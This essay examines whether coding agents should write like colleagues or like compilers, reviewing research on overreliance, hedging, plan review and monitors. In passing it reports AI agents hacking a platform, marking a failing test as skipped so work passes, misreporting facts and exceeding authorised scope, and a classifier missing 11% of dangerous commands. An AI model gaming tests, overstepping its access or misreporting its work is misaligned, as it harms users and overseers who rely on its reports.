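When crowdworkers edited text to make it less human-like, they removed uncertainty from statements of fact, where "maybe" sounded like a person hesitating, but added it to opinions, where "it may be" sounded more objective. A coding agent's diagnosis doesn't fit neatly into either category. "A race condition causes the crash" is phrased as a fact, but it is a guess until someone tests it, and deleting the "maybe" hides that uncertainty.

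Some participants also considered mistakes human-like and corrected errors to make a text seem more machine-like. A reader who shares that view might expect fewer mistakes in a report that sounds mechanical.

Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues didn't test whether the edits work. They found 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output, but only five had tested whether the changes made it seem less human-like, and such a test doesn't show whether people rely on it less.

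### What can get lost

In Miller's file, "The test passes" replaces "I verified that the test passes". The longer sentence includes a claim that the agent ran the test. Removing that claim helps the developer if it is false but deprives her of a useful fact if it is true. The shorter sentence could describe a test that ran a minute ago, one that ran before the last edit, or one that the agent only expects to pass.

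The agent can avoid this loss without using "I". For example, "Test run after the last edit: passed" keeps the fact and follows all seven rules. But the rules don't require the agent to include the fact, and the shorter sentence satisfies them equally well.

Dropping the subject can also hide who acted. "Discount table deleted" could mean that the agent deleted the table or that it found the table missing. A developer trying to recover the data needs to know which. "Discount table deleted by this session" makes that clear without using "I".

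Removing hedges is riskier. Miller's example changes "It seems like the issue might be a race condition" to "Race condition in the connection pool. Unverified." This is better because the warning is now about the evidence and is harder to mistake for politeness. But if the agent leaves out "Unverified", it presents a guess as a diagnosis. In the medical experiment described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI began with "I'm not sure, but", so removing a hedge without replacing it could make users less careful.

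Miller counted how many hedges disappeared but not how often "unverified" replaced them, so the model may be labelling its uncertain claims properly or may have stopped marking them. A stricter rule could tie the label to something a program can check. For example, it could require "unverified" after every claim about the code's behaviour unless the agent has run a relevant test since its last edit.

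Removing the markers explains only a small part of the drop in length. Without the rules, a conversation contained about three markers. Even if removing each one had also removed a 15-word sentence, the conversations would have become about 47 words shorter, but they shrank by 261. The other 200-plus words probably included some repetition or unnecessary examples, and may also have included caveats.

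Miller says the experiment didn't assess this, or whether the shorter answers were as correct. All the responses are public, so a researcher could start by listing the warnings and untested assumptions in the default answers to each task, then counting how many appear in the answers written under the rules.

Shorter reports would save a developer about a minute per conversation, at a reading speed of 240 words a minute. She could spend that minute on the diff or the next task.

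### Does plain wording make people check more?

No published experiment seems to have compared how many faults developers catch when using a colleague-like coding agent and a tool-like one. The closest experiment is about looking up facts.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw neutrally worded answers, while the other saw the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Participants could search elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

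The chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to whether people opened other pages. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. But the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot (p = 0.03).

That is some of the best evidence that friendly wording increases overreliance, but it isn't strong. Warmth raised agreement with correct answers by nearly as much (p = 0.057), so it may have made people more agreeable in general rather than worse at spotting errors. When the chatbot was wrong, people's accuracy was not significantly lower with the warm version, perhaps because many who rejected its answer picked another wrong one. The analysis also controlled for how difficult participants thought each question was for the chatbot. They rated this after reading its answer,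 so warmth could have influenced the rating, and controlling for it could distort the estimated effect of warmth.

The neutral chatbot wasn't tool-like either. Participants rated its warmth at 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what might happen if a company made a fairly pleasant agent gushing than if it made that agent terse.

Two experiments have changed only the pronoun. One is the 2024 study described earlier. In the other, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared "I" with "The system" among 1,530 US adults in four generations. They asked participants, among other things, how likely they were to check the answers elsewhere. Using "I" had no general effect, and the generations didn't differ in how they responded to it.

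Some evidence also suggests that plain wording could backfire. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni. In one, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's response and could then change their answer. The more human-like they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer to match it. In another, about moral decisions, participants preferred a human-like voice agent but followed a robotic one more. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to automation bias, since people tend to see machines as more objective than humans.

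Following an AI more often is a mistake only when the AI is wrong, and a simulated driving task produced no consistent difference. Still, the results matter for Miller's argument that coding agents should write like compilers. Developers seldom double-check a compiler because compilers are almost always right. If an agent writes like one, developers may trust it as much even if it is less reliable.

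### The missing experiment

The two-register experiment described earlier could settle the question if the developers reviewed code changes written in advance, to keep the agent's ability constant. Some changes would be sound, and others would contain planted faults, such as a discount fix that charges returning customers full price.

The colleague-like and tool-like reports have to match in length as well as content, which takes some care. The pair suggested at the start for the discount fix has the same facts in both versions, but 20 words in one and 12 in the other. This pair has 21 words in each:

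| Colleague-like | Tool-like |
|---|---|
| I changed line 42 of discount.py so that the discount applies once, and I ran all 31 checkout tests, which passed. | Line 42 of discount.py changed so that the discount applies once. All 31 tests in the checkout suite ran and passed. |

Before the experiment, people who don't know its purpose should read both versions and list the claims in each. If the lists differ, the two versions don't contain the same information.

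The main outcome should be whether the developer finds the fault, not how much she appears to check. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, agreement with wrong answers changed while visits to other pages didn't, and people who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a useful method. The researchers planted misinformation in a language model's responses, logged the actions of 77 people who used those responses in three tasks, and judged overreliance by how far the misinformation affected their final answers. People who relied on the model too much often went back to its responses, so a developer who keeps rereading the agent's report may also be relying on it rather than checking it.

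For the number of participants, the standard formula for comparing two proportions, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates in the two groups. Suppose 13.6% of developers with the colleague-like agent catch the fault, the same share as caught the dangerous command in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

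| Detection with the tool-like agent | Developers needed per group |
|---|---|
| 16% | about 3,400 |
| 20% | about 530 |
| 25% | about 180 |

Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 1,060 developers in total, almost exactly as many as Anthropic hired. That would be a large effect for a change of wording, since it means catching nearly 50% more faults. An experiment of that size could easily miss a smaller effect that would still matter across millions of sessions.

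The required sample size also depends on the starting rate, and people reviewing code may well catch more than people clicking through prompts. If half of the developers with the colleague-like agent found the fault, a study would need about 950 developers per group to detect the same rise of 6.4 percentage points.

The researchers would need fewer developers if each one reviewed several faulty changes. If each reviewed four, with a correlation of 0.3 between a developer's results on any two of them, about 250 developers per group would be enough to detect the rise from 13.6% to 20%. But a developer who finds the first fault will probably look harder for the next, so the researchers would also need to analyse results from the first faulty change separately.

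A company deciding whether to install Miller's rules would want a third group of developers, who read the agent's reports under those rules with no control on their length. If this group caught more faults than the group with matched tool-like reports, brevity would be a likely reason. If it caught fewer, the first thing to check would be whether the shorter reports had left out warnings.

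## What plain wording costs users, and other ways to keep them checking

People who want agents to write like tools hope this will make developers check more, but they also argue that human-like wording misleads users about what the software is and hides who is responsible for it. Critics reply that someone who treats an agent as an ordinary tool will misjudge what it is likely to do, and may find it tiring to supervise.

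### The case for tool-like agents

Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, is a prominent critic of software that says "I". "It's a deceit," he told the New York Times in December 2025. He and others in his field argue that users become unsure what they are dealing with when a tool with no inner life acts like a person.

In 2023, Shneiderman saw ChatGPT refuse a request by apologising and saying it couldn't help. He suggested it say instead that OpenAI had designed GPT-4 not to respond to such requests. That wording would "clarify responsibility", according to a passage from the same article quoted by FlowingData. Brookings makes the similar point that responsibility seems vaguer when a system "decided" something than when a company configured, tested and deployed the system.

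When a coding agent writes "Sorry, I can't push to main," the developer can't tell whether it lacks access or has misread its instructions. She can learn what to change from either "The project's rules block pushes to main" or "I can't push to main because the project's rules block it." Both help her because they state the cause, which the agent can do with or without "I".

Shneiderman also objects to calling AI a teammate. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), he thinks the metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities when they could use what computers do distinctively well. For example, a computer can show every changed line of code instead of describing the change from memory as a colleague would. The paper notes that most people in the field don't share his view. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes his alternative as a "supertool" that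 gives users control and predictable results.

Shneiderman and Mica Endsley sum up the user's role as "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". A developer already does this when she reads an agent's plan, approves it and stays ready to stop the agent as it works. By that standard, whether an agent is a tool depends more on the controls it gives her than on the pronouns it uses.

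Miller applies the argument to wording and wants coding agents to write like compilers. When a compiler reports an error, the developer only has to work out whether the report is correct and where the fault is. A greeting or an apology gives her something else to react to.

### The case for human-like agents

Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that people predict agents better when they think of them as human-like. The main example is an incident where OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents planned while others carried out the plans, some sacrificed themselves for the group, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Goedecke says these behaviors wouldn't surprise someone who thinks of agents as broadly human-like, but would each need a new explanation if agents were seen as ordinary programs. Similarly, saying that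 the chess program Stockfish is "trying to protect its king" explains a move better than describing its arithmetic does, even though Stockfish doesn't think.

This argument is about how users should think, not how agents should write, so a developer could accept it and still want terse reports. Accepting it might even lead her to check more. A Reddit user described an agent that responded to a failing test by marking it to be skipped, which a compiler doesn't do. A developer who thinks of the agent as a worker eager to finish might look for that shortcut, while one who thinks of it as a compiler might not.

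Comparing agents to people can also mislead users, because a correction usually doesn't carry over to an agent's next session. One incident explained after the fact is weak evidence that people generally predict an agent's behavior better by thinking of it as human-like.

Goedecke also answers the objection about responsibility. If overenthusiastic interns had carried out the hack, OpenAI would still be to blame, and nobody would need to deny that the interns were people. This is a good reply about who is at fault, but experiments are needed to determine whether human-like wording makes users forget who is at fault.

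Michael Muller defended letting AI systems use the first person in an exchange with Shneiderman, *On AI Anthropomorphism*. He suggested that the model is probably a "we", since it contains the writing of hundreds of thousands of people, but that the interface can be an "I" because that style seems to work for users. He added that people who used a personified Programmer's Assistant weren't confused about what it was. They could still have checked its code too little, since a developer who knows she is using software may still not open the diff.

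A lively agent may also be easier to supervise for hours. *Claudes just want to have fun!* (jonathanbreitg, 2026), a half-joking post, recommends joking with coding agents, which tend to joke back without special instructions. jonathanbreitg says that joking removed the drained feeling that used to build up and made the agent's obvious mistakes easier to accept. One commenter, who has agents act as cats, reports fewer headaches in sessions of four hours or more, and another calls the usual friendly persona "unbearably twee".

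These are three people's impressions, and none of them counted errors. A developer who enjoys the work might read more diffs late in the afternoon, when attention usually fades. But a developer who is patient with an agent's mistakes could also let more of them through.

### Which tasks call for a human-like assistant

Hüholt's dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (2026), reports three experiments on how the task affects what people want from an assistant. In the first, 113 people chose between a plain and a human-like version of an assistant. The human-like version said "I", greeted the user, apologised or expressed concern, and used emoticons. For a mental-health adviser, 63% chose the human-like version, while 70% chose the plain one for a smart-home controller. Some of these data appeared in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

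In the second experiment, 153 people rated the abilities an AI or human helper would need for four tasks, including coding. They wanted a greater ability to feel in a helper for mental-health and moral questions than in one for coding and information search (4.14 versus 3.36 out of 7), but the same ability to think and plan for both kinds of task (about 6.1). If developers think similarly, they would give up an agent's warmth more readily than its apparent competence.

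These results suggest that many developers wouldn't miss the greetings, but nobody in the study chose between two styles of coding assistant, and a preference about smart homes may not apply to coding. People in a pretest rated coding as more human-like (2.90) than monitoring a smart home (1.99), on a scale from 1 (very computer-like) to 7 (very human-like). Even for the smart home, 30% preferred the human-like version, and half the developers in the earlier refactoring study preferred an outgoing, confident personality.

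In the third experiment, 179 students did similar tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, which was given no instructions about style. Its language was much less emotional in the coding and search tasks than in the other two (scores of 3.2 and 12.6), and students trusted it more in the coding and search tasks. Models may therefore use some of the plain language users want without being told to, although newer models may behave differently.

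*Humanizing Machines* treats human-likeness as a setting that designers should adjust to a system's competence. That is difficult for a coding agent because its competence varies so much between tasks. The same agent may be excellent at renaming a function and poor at working out how two discount codes should combine.

### Writing with an AI that looks over your shoulder

An agent can also seem human-like in how it works. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a short opinion piece in a text editor with suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In the first version of the editor, suggestions appeared only when the writer asked for them. In the second, they appeared while the person was writing. The third added a cursor that wandered through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter.

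Many participants found live suggestions efficient because they could edit as they wrote, but also distracting. The AI's cursor helped them see which passage it was working on, but it also made some feel watched. One participant felt that something was chasing their own cursor and that they had to type faster.

Ratings of the AI as a communication partner averaged 76 for the first version, 65 for the second and 77 for the third. Yin and colleagues conclude that designers should make an agent's behavior either fully human-like or fully machine-like. The study gives limited support for this conclusion, because only 16 people rated each version and no version had a cursor without live suggestions.

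The cursor did more to make people feel they understood than to help them understand. Its movement imitated reading, but the model received the whole text at once. One participant realised this and still found the cursor informative. A coding agent that displays "Reading discount.py..." could similarly reassure a developer, but the developer would learn more from a record of the files the agent opened.

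Two participants' comments are relevant to the earlier question of whether politeness stops people from checking. One found the AI easier to ignore than a person because it had no emotions to consider. Another was more receptive to suggestions that seemed to have taken effort. If that reaction is common, users could accept patches more readily from an agent that appears to work hard, even if the patches are no better.

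### Faster checking and better checking

Whether users like an assistant, work quickly with it, understand it and catch its errors are four separate questions. The Karlsruhe experiments mainly examined whether users liked the assistant. The writing study covered that too, along with participants' impressions of how quickly they worked and how well they understood the assistant. Neither measured whether users caught the assistant's errors.

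*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, in which participants supervised Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log showed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

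The second study compared three summaries of a finished task. People found the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, fewer with a cited answer, and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's steps. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a tidy account of the steps can keep people from noticing a mistake in one of them.

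The researchers then built an interface based on the requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, although twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. A company that measured only satisfaction and speed would have judged the interface a success.

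### Other ways to keep users checking

The evidence on plan review is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which people verified and steered an AI's data analysis better when the AI broke the work into goals and assumptions they could edit. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a separate study by He and colleagues, in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately. Plan review also can't catch mistakes the agent makes later.

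A coding agent can link each claim in its report to a test result or a changed line, which makes the claim easier to check. In five studies with 731 people, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent claiming to have finished a task state what the task required, which conditions it tested and what remains to be verified. They also suggest asking whether the evidence comes from the version of the code that the report describes.

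Links don't guarantee a sound report. In one test from *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 labels that agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others exceeded their authorised scope. A developer who sees a correct "passed" label may stop checking and miss a false sentence beside it.

Cognitive forcing makes users form their own judgment before they accept the AI's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests applying it to code review, where a reviewer might have to name the failure they expect before seeing the test result. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people tended to find the most effective ones frustrating.

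Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog*, three such measures failed among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the dropout-prediction experiment described earlier, committing to an answer first made people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* by having 214 people review plans and drafts from GPT-4o for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some people first answered questions about what each step assumed. For the discount bug, a developer might have to say whether the plan assumes one discount code per order. Others answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none.

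People who answered the assumptions questions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted the most. This was the only significant difference in overreliance, so although the abstract says the assumptions questions reduced overreliance "most effectively", they weren't significantly better than no questions. An adjusted analysis in the paper even shows lower odds of a correct judgment with the assumptions questions than with none, but it also reverses which tasks were harder, so it may have the outcome backwards. Neither kind of question measurably increased mental load, and people considered the what-if questions more helpful despite doing worse with them.

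A product could also ask for approval less often and only for larger decisions, with a monitor choosing the few to show the user. Suppose repetition alone explains why the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers stopped fell from 17% to 5%. In a long session, this approach would then stop more dangerous commands than asking about everything if the monitor picked them out more than about 30% of the time (5 ÷ 17).

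*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses real coding sessions to test whether a monitor can identify decisions that users later objected to, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup. Because the cases come from users' objections, the test leaves out decisions that users should have questioned but didn't. Choosing what users see also may not make them better at dealing with it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison in which the oversight method affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well users corrected those actions.

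Automated checks have the strongest results. Anthropic found that its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%). Testers stopped 143, including only 6 that the classifier had let through. Adding human approval of every action to the classifier would therefore have raised the total to 943 (89.6%), a gain of about half a percentage point.

The programmer Simon Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11%. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier looks for dangerous actions, not incorrect code. It isn't designed to block an edit that wrongly charges returning customers full price, because changing a project file counts as a safe action.

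Automated checks can also increase the work that reaches reviewers. Anthropic reports that people who use auto mode in its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. If their reviewers have no more time than before, each request gets about 20% less review time.

| Measure | What it changes | What it costs | Evidence that it catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | How reports sound, and often their length | Warmth, and possibly caveats | None from coding agents |
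| Plan review | When the user checks | Time, and later mistakes still get through | Users reject 39% of plans, but nobody has counted the faults they catch |
| Evidence-linked reports | How easily the user can check a claim | Longer reports and some false reassurance | Indirect: cheaper checking reduced overreliance in other tasks |
| Cognitive forcing | Whether the user thinks before accepting | Time and annoyance | Mixed, with no clear gain over no questions in Ghosh and colleagues' study |
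| Fewer, larger approvals | Which decisions the user sees | The monitor may leave out the one that matters | Indirect: testers caught less as prompts accumulated |
| Automated checks | Who reviews each action | Computing time, and wrong code still gets through | 89% of planted commands blocked, compared with 13.6% by people |

A team could reasonably leave routine commands to an automated check and save developers' attention for plans and finished code. For finished code, evidence-linked reports look most promising, because they make checking easier and don't depend on the developer's mood or patience. Forcing questions are better kept for a few risky changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that adding them without relaxing an impossible deadline may leave developers less time to think about the most consequential cases.

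### A report that keeps "I"

An agent can keep the first person and drop the social talk. For the discount bug, it could report:

"I changed line 42 of discount.py so that reloading the page no longer applies the discount twice. I then ran the 31 checkout tests, and all passed (output in checkout-tests.log). I wrote one of them, the reload test, in this session. I haven't checked orders with two discount codes, or the live site, which I can't open."

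Each "I" goes with something the agent did or couldn't do. The third sentence is especially useful because it identifies the test as new. An agent's own test can share the mistakes in its code, so the developer knows to read that test first. A tool-like report could include the same information without "I", but the pronoun had no overall effect on trust in large experiments, so there is little reason to ban it.

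*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends much the same compromise. It advises designers to avoid unnecessary language that implies a human identity, feelings or personal opinions, but not to assume that every use of the first person has the same effect.

A chattier agent might have added "Great catch!", "Sorry about the trouble" and "You're all set now!" The first two are harmless padding in most reports. With the third, the agent would be claiming success without evidence and contradicting its own list of what it didn't check.

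The report has 57 words, takes about 15 seconds to read, and is easy to correct. If the developer finds that orders with two codes still get the discount twice, Yang and colleagues would have the agent name the claim it is revising, keep the work that is still valid, and say what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. The agent could write, "The reload fix works for orders with one code but not two. I still need to fix the two-code case and run a test for it. The test output will show whether it worked."

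The "Not checked" line is the part most likely to fail. If it lists the live site in every report, developers will learn to skip it, as they do with permission prompts. The line also depends on the agent detecting what it hasn't checked. A program could use the session's records to list some of these gaps, such as tests that haven't run since the last edit, but it couldn't list a case that nobody thought of.

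Nobody seems to have tested a report like this on developers. An agent can still joke with users who enjoy it, as long as it writes plainly when it asks them to accept a change.
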